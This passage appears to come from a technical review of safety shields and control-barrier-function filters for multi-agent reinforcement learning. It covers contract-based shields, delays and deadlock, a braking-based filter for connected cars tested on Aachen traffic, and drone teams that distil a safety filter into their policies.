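$$\text{Next}(x, a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for every } x \in W \text{ and every } a \in R_1(x) \times \dots \times R_n(x),$$

where $\text{Next}(x, a)$ contains every state that can follow. The proof is then short. The team starts in $W$, each step keeps it there, and no state in $W$ breaks a promise.

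Before training, a program searches through possible contracts and keeps those that pass. During training, the team tries the approved contracts for a few episodes at a time and favours those that have recently earned the most reward. The team can therefore assign the right of way based on reward, whereas Melcer and colleagues' algorithm assigns it arbitrarily.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back. Without promises from the other two, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. If they promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let it through.

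In this task and two others, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the rule directly. In the other three tasks, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and almost as much as a shielded team under central control. For the line of cars, only 22 of the 12,001 candidate contracts in the search passed.

These teams had only two or three learning agents, and each configuration had three training runs. Contracts recover useful actions, but each check still uses a model of the whole team's state, which grows as agents are added. The same growth makes central shields impractical for large teams. Brorholt and colleagues' ordered promises do more to limit it in problems where a natural order exists.

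### When the model is wrong

Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they got them right. Such mistakes are easy to make even in the corridor example. Suppose blue is in cell 1, against the wall, orange is in cell 2, and both try to move left. A model that tracks only the distance between them might predict that they stay one cell apart, so the shield would allow both moves. But the wall stops blue, and orange runs into blue.

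A shield can also be unsafe because its probabilities are estimated from limited data. If a robot never slips in 1,000 trials, the obvious estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, but a robot that slips on average once in 1,000 moves has a 37 per cent chance of completing the same trials without slipping. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that shields built on a single estimate of each probability can allow safety violations. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities that are consistent with the data. This is sensible, but the method covers only a single agent, and it limits the probability of violations rather than ruling them out.

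In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the shield without a model or a written rule. This avoids errors in a hand-written model, but a learned shield may be wrong in situations its training didn't cover.

The model also includes the other agents. Melcer and colleagues' 2024 method assumes that every agent follows the protocol, which human drivers won't. Even shields from two companies that use the same algorithm could conflict, because the right of way it assigns is arbitrary. If one company's shields give priority to northbound cars and the other's to eastbound cars, both shields can let their cars go at the same time, and the cars can collide as the pair from different training runs did.

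### When a message is late or lost

A central shield also needs current information. Suppose blue is in cell 2 and orange is in cell 5, and they move towards each other. This is safe, because they end up in cells 3 and 4. But if the shield's information is one step old, the robots may already be in cells 3 and 4, and the same joint action would make them collide.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) presents shields that stay safe when data arrive late. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that describes the approach, the game includes the worst expected delay, so the shield permits only actions that are safe in every state the world could be in by now. The tests used the driving simulator CARLA and included cars meeting at intersections. The guarantee holds for delays up to the limit in the model. It does not cover messages that never arrive, in which case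 even staying put can be unsafe if the other robot keeps approaching.

Contracts need far fewer messages, since agents communicate only to choose a contract between episodes. Losing one of those messages could still be serious. If the team switches from "northbound first" to "eastbound first" and the northbound car doesn't receive the change, both cars may go at the same time.

### When nobody moves

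Two cars can wait at a junction forever without breaking a rule against collisions. Researchers often prove that a shield is "deadlock-free", but the term usually means only that the shield always permits at least one action, which may be waiting. These shields also enforce only rules whose violations show up within a finite time. "Both cars eventually cross" isn't such a rule, because however long the cars have waited, they might still cross later.

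In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) tested shields on two agents moving at random on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. Without a shield, 72.7 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and both agents reached their targets in the rest. A very cautious shield prevented every collision, but only about 5 per cent of runs succeeded because it often forced the agents to stay where they were. A more permissive shield also prevented every collision, and 93 per cent of runs succeeded when the agents could see two cells in each direction. When they could see nothing around them, the permissive shield failed to find any safe action in about a third of runs.

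The same problem arises in path-finding for large groups of robots. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) explains that a simple shield, which makes robots wait whenever their moves conflict, can cause deadlock if the robots keep proposing the same moves. The paper replaces this shield with CS-PIBT, which gives the robots priorities and considers each robot's other possible moves before making it wait. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) finds that adding CS-PIBT can change which learned policy performs best, so a good result may be due more to the shield than to the policy.

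*Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) adds a rule that steers the team away from arrangements it has already been in, which should help break up loops. In dense crowds, though, the robots can form one large group of conflicts, and shielding then takes much of the running time.

Engineers can also forbid deadlock explicitly. In one of Adalat and colleagues' tasks, two trains meet on a single track and must never become deadlocked. Of 4,097 candidate contracts, 337 passed. For road traffic, a time limit such as "no car waits more than 60 seconds" would turn the vague requirement to keep moving into a rule that a shield can enforce. But the limit may be impossible to meet in heavy traffic, and the model would need a timer for every car. With one-second steps, timers for five cars would multiply the number of states by more than 700 million.

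## A braking-based safety filter for connected cars

A shield's finite model grows with every robot, grid cell and timer, so it is a poor fit for cars, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Control barrier functions (CBFs) express safety as a formula for the remaining margin, so they need no grid. A filter built on one can adjust a policy's action slightly instead of replacing it. With most such filters, though, a car can end up in a state where no adjustment keeps it safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) presents a filter that provably avoids such states, as long as the cars and their radios meet the proof's assumptions.

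### A margin and a limit on how fast it may shrink

A CBF starts from a safety margin $h(x)$, a number calculated from the state $x$. For a car approaching an obstacle, $h$ can be the distance between them. The safe set contains every state where $h(x) \ge 0$.

As Ames, Coogan and colleagues recount in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside such a set if and only if $h$ never decreases at the edge, where $h = 0$. A CBF extends this condition to the whole set, so that the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly once it is small. For a controller that acts in steps, the rule is

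$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\lambda$, above 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a margin of 50 m may fall by 10 m in one step, and a margin of 1 m by only 20 cm. If the margin starts at zero or more and the rule holds at every step, the margin never becomes negative. The rule is also useful after a disturbance. If a gust of wind pushes the margin to −1 m, the next margin must be at least −0.8 m, which brings the system back towards the safe set.

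The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the rule above,}$$

where $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the action the policy proposes and $u$ is the action the car carries out. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², but the rule requires braking at 1 m/s² or more. The filter brakes at exactly 1 m/s². If the policy had proposed braking at 3 m/s², the filter would have changed nothing.

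### Why looking one step ahead fails

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a fixed obstacle 5 m away. The controller acts every 0.1 s, and the margin may fall by up to 20 per cent per step. At its current speed the car covers 1 m in the next step, leaving 4 m, which the rule permits, so the filter does nothing. But a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ m to stop, so the crash was already unavoidable.

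One step later, the margin is 4 m and may fall by only 0.8 m, but the car covers 0.975 m even at full braking. No available action satisfies the rule, so the optimisation problem has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds.

A stricter rule helps only partly. If the margin may fall by just 5 per cent per step, the car starts to slow down 20 m from the obstacle, twice as far away as necessary, and the rule still fails at 20 m/s. Engineers can also include speed in the margin. Ames and colleagues describe a cruise controller with $h = D - \tau v$, where $D$ is the distance to the car ahead, $v$ is the follower's speed and $\tau$ is a minimum time gap. With $\tau = 1$ s, the controller reserves 10 m at 10 m/s, just enough to stop for a fixed obstacle. At 20 m/s it reserves 20 m, but the car needs 40 m because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

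These filters lack recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a filter which finds a safe action now will find one at every later step. Without it, cars can crash even if the safety theorem is correct. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) combines MARL with barrier functions and proves that its cars are safe if the barrier conditions hold at every step. In simulated traffic, 93 to 99 per cent of the cars reached their destinations, far more than with methods without barriers. The remaining failures may be partly due to infeasible steps or the approximate vehicle model. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists feasibility and deadlock as the open problems for filters of this kind.

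### Judging each action by a full stop

The remedy is to check whether the car could still avoid a collision after the action. Ames and colleagues described a barrier function equal to the smallest margin along an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) compares a standard filter with one that predicts a fallback manoeuvre, for a vehicle with limited controls. The standard filter could violate safety because it called for more than the vehicle could deliver, while the predictive filter reacted earlier and stayed safe.

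Xu and colleagues apply this idea to a whole team of cars. Their fallback is for every car to brake as hard as it can until it stops, while steering along the middle of its route. The filter predicts this joint stop and records the smallest margin along the way:

$$B(x_k) = \min_{t \ge 1}\ h\big(\text{state after } t \text{ steps of braking from } x_k\big).$$

It then applies the CBF rule to $B$ instead of $h$:

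$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k).$$

There is one such rule for each pair of cars and for each side of a car's lane. In the example of the fixed obstacle, $B$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 5 m from the obstacle, $B$ is $5 - 10 = -5$ m, which correctly shows that the car can no longer stop in time. At 15 m it is 5 m, and one more step at full speed would lower it to 4 m, the lowest value that the 20 per cent rule permits. From then on the car has to brake, so the filter steps in at 15 m, while the one-step filter acted too late.

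To prove recursive feasibility, suppose that $B$ is zero or more, so the joint stop is safe from start to finish. If all the cars carry out its first step, the smallest margin in the rest of the stop cannot be lower than the smallest margin in the whole stop. Braking therefore never lowers $B$, so it always satisfies the rule. If the cars choose other actions that satisfy the rule, $B$ is still zero or more at the next step, and braking is available again.

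The prediction must extend until every car has stopped. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) sets the same requirement for any filter with a braking fallback. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s², Xu and colleagues' formula gives a prediction length of 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds.

The filter also uses the true rectangular shape of each car. Many earlier filters treat a vehicle as a disc. A disc that covers a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide is 5 m across, so two such discs could not pass each other on an ordinary road.

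This approach can forbid safe actions. Suppose a car could cross safely ahead of another by keeping its speed, but if it stopped halfway, the other car could not stop in time. The filter rejects the crossing because it checks whether the car could stop safely partway, even though the car has no reason to stop there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a robot in a narrow corridor with a side pocket. An obstacle faster than the robot repeatedly sweeps through the corridor. Two filters that check only an early switch to the fallback kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached its goal. A third filter, gatekeeper, checks whether the robot could follow its normal policy for longer and switch later. It let the robot wait for the obstacle to pass and then reach the goal.

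### Dividing the gap between two cars

The rule for a pair of cars depends on what both do, but each car has to choose its action without knowing the other's. If each car only keeps its distance from where the other would be if it braked, the two can still get too close when both deviate from the braking plan. Suppose the plan puts two points 5 m apart, but each ends up shifted 1 m towards the other and 3 m to the same side. Each is still 5 m from the other's planned position, since $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$, but the two points are only 3 m apart.

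Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring both movements along one fixed direction, the line of the shortest gap between the two cars in the braking prediction. Along that line, the movements simply add up. After $t$ steps of the prediction, the two cars together may use up

$$\eta_t = d_t - \varepsilon - (1-\lambda)\,B$$

of the gap, where $d_t$ is the predicted distance between them and $\varepsilon$ is the required clearance, 10 cm in the experiments. Each car gets a share of $\eta_t$, and the two shares add up to 1. If $B$ is 3 m and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the cars can use 1.5 m at the moment when they are predicted to be closest, which leaves at least 1.5 m plus the clearance.

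The formula gives the larger share to the car that is approaching the other. When one car follows another with their centres three car lengths apart, the rear car gets 80 per cent, or 1.2 m in this example. An equal split would waste room on the front car, which is moving away.

At each step, a car needs only one message from each of its neighbours, giving the neighbour's position, speed, steering and route. Cars don't have to announce their intended actions, unlike robots under a central shield. However, the filter rejects some safe combinations of actions, in which one car uses more than its share and the other uses less.

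The exact optimisation problem is hard to solve, so the filter solves a simplified version and checks the result against the exact rules. If the result fails, the filter corrects it up to three times and, if it still fails, applies full braking, which always passes. On a simulated roundabout, 95 per cent of steps took less than 14 milliseconds even with 50 cars, because each car had at most about a dozen relevant neighbours. With 20 or more cars, a central version of the filter took longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

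### Training, driving and fine-tuning

The same calculation has three uses. During initial training, it serves as a reward that penalises each action by how far it breaks the rule for $B$. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with this reward, ten with a reward based on time to collision, and ten with a reward based on the one-step rule. On the training maps, the policies collided 0.05, 0.86 and 0.71 times per kilometre respectively. On new maps, the rates were 0.59, 1.27 and 1.61. Looking further ahead reduced collisions, but it did not make the policies safe on new maps.

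The second use is as a filter while the cars drive. To make the test hard, the researchers used ten half-trained policies that drove fast and crashed often. The maps were of a real roundabout and a real junction in Aachen, Germany. Each filter had 60 runs of one simulated minute, with 12 or 16 cars. A run lost the guarantee if $B$ became negative at any step. A fallback is a switch to full braking when the filter finds no better action.

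| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step rule with exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best earlier one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Backup CBF with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, simple equal split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
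| Xu and colleagues, central version | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, full method | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

The one-step filters had no solution in 18 to 59 per cent of steps, and all their collisions followed such a step. The version with exact shapes also crashed, so crude geometry was not the main cause. The simple equal split, which fails in the example of the two points, also lost the guarantee in four runs, though without a crash.

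Every filter that predicted a fallback manoeuvre prevented all collisions, so on that measure the new method is no better than older ones. However, it intervenes more smoothly than model predictive shielding, which replaces a rejected action with full braking. Shielding did so 20 times as often as the new method, although almost as many cars reached their destinations. The measure of lost guarantees somewhat favours the new method because it uses that method's own definition of safety, which counts a car with a negative $B$ as unsafe even though it might still escape by swerving.

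The comparison does not include gatekeeper. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others, so it would be a strong competitor. But it has to predict what the normal policy will do over several seconds, which for a team would mean simulating every car's neural network.

The third use is to keep the filter running while a policy continues to train on a new map. Without a filter, policies trained with the time-to-collision reward crashed 2.29 times per kilometre during this stage. With the new filter, there were no collisions in any of 20 training runs. A policy could learn to rely on the filter, so Xu and colleagues subtract reward whenever the filter changes an action. By the end of training, the filter changed 6.1 per cent of actions, down from 13.7 per cent. When the researchers tested the policies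 without the filter, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, which is still about one crash every 25 km. Policies trained with model predictive shielding did equally well in this test, which suggests that the improvement comes from training with a good filter, not this one in particular.

### Replacing 1,264 human drivers

The last experiment used drone recordings of the same roundabout. Xu and colleagues selected 112 periods with only cars and vans, in which 1,264 vehicles drove a total of 115 km. They replaced each vehicle with a simulated car or van that entered at the recorded time and speed and followed the same route. The experiment therefore compares all-human traffic with all-automated traffic and does not test the policies alongside human drivers.

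| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No automated vehicle collided or touched the edge of its lane, and the median travel time was 14 per cent shorter. The ride was much less comfortable, however, because acceleration changed more abruptly (higher jerk). The absence of crashes is weak evidence on its own, because at the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, human drivers would almost certainly also complete 115 km without one. The proof is stronger evidence, and the experiment mainly shows that cars can obey the filter without driving slowly.

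About 90 per cent of the time saved came before the cars joined the ring. The gap to the next circulating car at which half of drivers would enter was 3.9 seconds for humans and 1.4 seconds for the policies. In one case shown in the paper, an automated car pulled in and the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. A human driver in the same position had waited 5.4 seconds.

The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it lets a car enter whenever all the cars could still stop in time, even if the other car has priority. This may make traffic more efficient overall, since a short delay for one car can spare another a long wait. But the entering car relies on the other one to brake, which is what made the self-play cars in Tartu risky. Here the other car will brake because it runs the same filter.

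### What the proof takes for granted

The proof holds only if the model of how the cars move is accurate. Suppose one car follows another at 50 km/h and both can brake at 6 m/s². If they brake together, the gap between them stays the same, so the filter would permit a gap of 10 cm. But if the rear car's brakes are worn and it can only brake at 5 m/s², it needs 3.2 m more to stop and hits the car in front. The filter can use a different braking limit for each vehicle, as it did for the vans, but the limits have to be right, including on wet roads. The guarantee also covers only the moments when the controller acts, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between one such moment and the next.

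The cars must also start in a state from which they could all stop together safely, and any car that joins later must keep such a stop possible. A simulator can ensure this by choosing where cars appear, but on a street, a car can pull out of a hidden driveway when it is already too late to stop.

The third assumption is that all cars cooperate and receive one another's messages reliably and without delay. *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) notes that most cooperative driving systems assume perfect delivery, although real networks delay and lose messages. On a test bed in Dresden, *VALISENS* (2025) measured a delay of at most 5 milliseconds. Even in that short time, two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, get 14 cm closer. This is more than the required clearance of 10 cm, so the clearance would have to grow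 to allow for the delay.

Losses are harder to bound. *CooperScene* (2026) found that packet loss and delay vary over time and are unavoidable on real channels, because vehicles move, signals interfere and many radios compete for the same channel. *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions* (Capelli, Fouad and colleagues, 2021) used barrier functions to keep real robots within radio contact of one another, and found that communication delays affected the robots significantly.

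Under the proof, a car that knows it has missed a message can brake fully without breaking the guarantee, because full braking requires no information about the other cars and always satisfies the rule. Xu and colleagues do not test this. Cars usually broadcast standard safety messages ten times a second, according to *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025). The filter acts equally often, so every lost message would trigger a moment of hard braking. Frequent losses would make the cars stop repeatedly, and a stationary car can also cause harm, as it did in the San Francisco blackout. Braking also doesn't help when the receiver treats a late message as current, or when it has never heard from one of the other cars.

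### When some of the drivers are human

Few cars can send such messages today. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (Arockiasamy, 2026) describes large-scale deployment as still limited, although its calculations from real traffic data suggest that the radio channel could handle it. For many years, therefore, most of the vehicles an automated car meets will be driven by humans and will neither broadcast messages nor run a safety filter. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

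Even if cameras measured a human driver's position and speed perfectly, the joint stop would no longer be a valid fallback, because the human might not brake. For example, suppose a circulating car is moving at 8.8 m/s and is 1.4 seconds, or about 12 m, from the point where another car is waiting to enter. An automated car could stop within 6.5 m, so the filter can allow the entry, but a human driver who expects the right of way may keep going.

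A filter for mixed traffic would have to predict a range of human behaviour, including carrying on at full speed, and permit only actions that are safe in every case. That would require larger gaps, which would probably remove much of the 14 per cent saving. The filter would also have to ignore some possibilities, such as an oncoming driver suddenly swerving across the centre line, because otherwise no car could safely use a two-way road. Any guarantee would therefore depend on a judgement about which human behaviour to rule out. *Mixed Traffic* (2025) proposes a barrier-based controller for junctions with traffic lights whose safety guarantees are meant to cover human-driven vehicles as well, but it was also tested in simulation.

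Conflicting software could cause similar trouble even if every car were automated, because the proof requires each pair of cars to divide the gap by the same formula. If one manufacturer's following car takes 80 per cent of the gap and another manufacturer's leading car takes 50 per cent, the shares add up to 130 per cent and the guarantee no longer holds. The formula is a convention, so manufacturers would have to agree on it, for example through a technical standard.

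A connected car whose radio fails is much like a human-driven car to the cars around it, so even a fully automated city would need a way to handle vehicles that don't communicate. The current filter is better suited to closed sites such as container terminals, where one operator can control every vehicle, install the same software in each and keep people off the roadway.

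## Drone teams that train with a filter and fly without it

The filter for connected cars runs whenever the cars drive and needs a new message from every neighbour ten times a second. A small drone has little computing power to spare and can lose its radio link. Some researchers therefore use a filter only during training, and try to teach the policy to avoid unsafe actions so that the team can fly without the filter.

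### Swarms that learned by crashing in simulation

Early swarms with learned policies had no filter. Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained four-rotor drones in a simulator and then flew up to eight real Crazyflies, which are research drones about 10 cm across. In one test, two groups of four swapped places by flying through each other. Each drone's policy set the thrust of its four motors from the drone's own motion and its neighbours' relative positions and velocities.

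Only the reward discouraged collisions. A drone lost 5 points for each collision, and up to 10 points a second for flying within two frame widths of another drone. It also lost 1 point for every second it spent a metre away from its target, so a collision carried the same penalty as five seconds spent a metre out of position.

The policy worked well enough for a team of eight drones, in which each drone collided about once in 50 minutes of simulated flight. When Batra and colleagues used the same policy for 128 drones, each one collided every seven seconds. Another four hours of training with the larger team increased the time between collisions to 44 seconds. They attribute many of the remaining collisions to cascades, in which one collision affects several drones.

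Huang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm*, added obstacles. A collision lasts only one or two of an episode's 1,500 steps, so it has little influence on training. They recorded the simulation state 1.5 seconds before each crash and restarted training from that point, which cut the share of drones that collided during an episode from 12 to 5 per cent. Eight real drones then flew among obstacles.

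Huang and colleagues also compared their learned policy with a filter based on barrier functions. In a simulated team of eight, 1 per cent of drones collided when using the filter and 3 per cent when using the policy, but the filter took 21 milliseconds per decision and the policy took 5. The policy also coped with 15 cm gaps between obstacles, where the filter performed badly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no guarantees. Like Batra's team, they relied on a simulator in which drones could crash as often as training required.

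### A calculation for every pair

A filter would prevent those crashes, but a central one has to handle every pair of drones. A team of $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 3 drones form 3 pairs and 20 form 190. In a square arena with two obstacles, the walls and obstacles add 120 constraints for 20 drones. The filter can't treat all these constraints separately, because slowing one drone may put it in the way of another.

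The Berkeley study *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) timed a joint safety filter. The filter's calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for 20. The study's learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per agent, regardless of team size.

The 16.9 milliseconds still fits within the 50 milliseconds between decisions, but if the time kept growing at the same rate, a team of 40 would need about 70 milliseconds. Communication may be the harder problem, since a central filter can't start until it has every drone's state and proposed action. Dividing the filter among the agents, as Xu and colleagues do for cars, removes the central computer, but the agents still have to exchange messages.

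### What the filter hides

Gadipudi and colleagues use the central filter only during training, where a simulator supplies all this information instantly. Their agents are discs 30 cm across that must cross a 10-metre arena with two or four round obstacles. The filter corrects every unsafe action, and they recorded no collisions during training.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard algorithm in which a critic scores possible actions and the policy shifts towards those with high scores. Three agents trained using SAC with the filter on collided in 98 per cent of episodes when they flew without it.

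One cause is that the filter prevents the agent from being penalized for reckless proposals. Suppose an agent has a margin of 20 cm to an obstacle, and the barrier rule lets it approach at no more than 0.6 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 1 m/s or 2 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s, and the agent earns the same reward. This gives the critic no basis for scoring the faster proposal lower, and the 30-point penalty for hitting an obstacle never applies. Without the filter, an agent flying at 2 m/s would cross both the margin and the rule's extra 7.5 cm buffer and hit the obstacle in about a seventh of a second.

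The other cause is a gap in the data. The filter slows agents down well before they touch, so the recordings contain hardly any situations in which two agents are very close and still approaching each other fast. A small mistake can put an unfiltered policy in such a situation, where it has to extrapolate.

### Copying the filter's answers

For the first problem, Gadipudi and colleagues use implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns only from actions the agents carried out. In the example, the recorded action is 0.6 m/s, so the critic never has to score the proposed 2 m/s. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted in proportion to $e^{3A}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. An action whose advantage is 0.5 higher thus counts about 4.5 times as much. For actions that the filter corrected, the weight is also multiplied by up to six.

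For the second problem, the training program invents near-collisions. At every update it assembles 256 situations. In 40 per cent of them, it places agents within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or one another, heading towards it. The rest come from the recordings, half of them with random changes. A simple controller proposes flying towards the goal, the filter corrects that proposal, and the policy learns to give the same answer by minimising

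$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\|\frac{\pi(o_i) - y_i}{u_{\max}}\right\|^2\right],$$

where $\pi(o_i)$ is the policy's action for agent $i$ given its observation $o_i$, $y_i$ is the filter's answer, and $u_{\max}$ is the largest action available. Nobody carries out these actions, so they can't cause a crash. The filter takes the whole scene into account, while the policy has to manage with what one agent senses within three metres.

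The table shows what each part contributes. The researchers trained all the policies with three agents and four obstacles, then tested them without the filter in the same setting and in one with 16 agents and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
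| SAC and copying | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Copying alone | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| IQL and copying | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Most of the safety comes from copying. Copying alone leads to fewer collisions in the large team than the full method, although more agents fail to reach their goals. The full method's results depend heavily on how much weight it gives to copying. When the researchers doubled that weight, collisions among 16 agents fell from 7.0 to 1.3 per cent and just as many agents reached their goals. When they cut it to a fifth of its original value, collisions rose to 36 per cent. All of these versions had a perfect record with three agents, the size of the training team, so tests at that size alone would not have revealed the differences.

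### How much margin a copying error can cost

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove bounds on how copying errors affect safety when the policy sets each agent's velocity directly. Let $h$ be the margin to an obstacle or another agent, measured from the edge of a safety buffer. The barrier rule allows a closing speed of at most $\alpha h$, with $\alpha = 3$ per second. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds that speed. For an obstacle, $\nu$ is at most the difference between the policy's action and the filter's output, provided the filter's output obeys the rule. For a pair of agents, $\nu$ can be up to $\sqrt{2}$ times that difference.

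If an agent starts with a margin of zero or more, and $\nu$ never exceeds some value $\bar\nu$, then at every later step

$$h \ge -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the policy is never more than 0.15 m/s too fast. The agent can then intrude at most 5 cm into the 7.5 cm buffer around obstacles, so it doesn't collide. At 5 cm, the rule requires it to back away at 0.15 m/s, so a policy that is 0.15 m/s too fast stands still. The errors don't add up over time, and any excess below 0.225 m/s is harmless.

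That result needs a limit on the largest error, but training only reduces the average. To get from one to the other, the proof assumes coverage: the agents in use must not encounter any kind of situation more than $C$ times as often as the copying step sampled it. The chance of having hit a given obstacle or agent at any one step is then at most

$$\frac{C\;\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the width of the buffer and the average covers the situations used for copying. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and the bound for the whole episode is 1,000 times as large.

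With the study's own numbers, this bound is too loose to certify a flight as safe. In one set of policies, the root-mean-square value of $\nu$ was 0.05 m/s. With $C = 1$ and a 7.5 cm buffer, the formula gives about 5 per cent per step, which adds up to far more than 100 per cent over an episode. The copying error in training is more useful as a warning sign. Across 21 sets of results for velocity-controlled agents, policies with a larger error tended to have more collisions (rank correlation 0.86).

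Even as a warning sign, the copying error in training is useful only for the situations used in training. One group of policies collided in 0.7 per cent of episodes with five agents and in 16.3 per cent with 16. The copying error in training was the same in both cases because it does not depend on the size of the team that will fly. The agents in the larger team met situations that training had rarely sampled, and there the difference from the filter's output was more than three times as large.

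Real drones can't change their velocity instantly, so Gadipudi and colleagues flew policies that control acceleration. For these policies, the proof has an extra term for what happens between decisions, and this term can use up most of the buffer. In one simulated test, agents that approached at an angle lost 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm buffer. The researchers therefore measured the safety of these policies instead of relying on the proof.

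### Results without the filter

In simulation, the policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Of those episodes, 1,200 tested coordination among three agents, and the other 600 had a single agent. This is enough testing to rule out frequent collisions but not rare ones. In the hardest setting, 93 to 95 per cent of agents reached their goals.

Policies that received the whole scene did worse there, colliding in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes. All of these collisions were with obstacles, and they happened when agents cut into narrow gaps that the local-sensing policies waited to pass through. The two groups also used different network designs, so the extra information may not be the cause.

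Agents trained with CBF-RL, an earlier method that uses the reward to discourage unsafe proposed actions, collided in up to 44 per cent of episodes with local sensing. CBF-RL was a weak baseline in the four-obstacle setting, where its three agents reached few of their goals even with the filter on. It was developed for single agents, and Gadipudi and colleagues tried only three values for its main weight.

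They then tested the acceleration policies trained with three agents in larger teams, without retraining. Teams of up to eight had no collisions. With 20 agents and random starting points, 3.3 per cent of episodes had a collision and over 99 per cent of agents reached their goals. Crossing a circle to the opposite side was harder, and collisions occurred in that task with teams of more than twelve.

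Finally, teams of three or five Crazyflie drones flew at a fixed height in a room. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. In the other flight, two drones met in a tight opening between obstacles, and the policy steered them together until they touched. The drones had followed their commands closely, so the policy was at fault. That flight had only three drones, as in training, which shows that a collision-free record in simulation is weak evidence of safety in a layout the simulation did not include.

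The drones also flew slowly. The researchers shrank the arena to 3.75 metres and slowed the motion by half, which limited each drone to about 0.4 m/s along each axis, whereas Batra's drones reached 4 m/s. A motion-capture system measured each drone's position. The drones exchanged no messages, but each one depended on its link to a laptop that ran the policy for all of them.

### Learned barriers for a thousand drones

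Gadipudi and colleagues copy a filter whose barrier they wrote by hand. Other groups learn the barrier as well, which is useful when the equations of motion are too complicated for a simple formula. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) treats the team as a graph that links each agent to whatever lies within its sensing range. One network calculates a safety margin from these links, and another chooses the action. Both accept any number of neighbours, so a policy trained with eight agents can run in a team of 1,024. In the same tests, the hand-written central filter needed more computing power than was available for teams of more than 32 agents.

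To train the margin, the program needs examples of safe and unsafe situations. It labels a situation unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if the current policy would avoid collisions for a set number of steps, 32 in most tests. It leaves all other situations unlabelled. The second network learns to copy a filter based on this margin. Deng and colleagues copy a filter in a similar way. Because dangerous situations are scarce, they store safe and unsafe ones separately and draw from both in a fixed ratio.

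Zhang and colleagues prove that one valid graph barrier makes a team of any size safe. But their trained network is only a candidate for such a barrier, because nobody has checked that it meets the required conditions everywhere. In addition, the conditions hold during flight only if every other agent follows the same policy.

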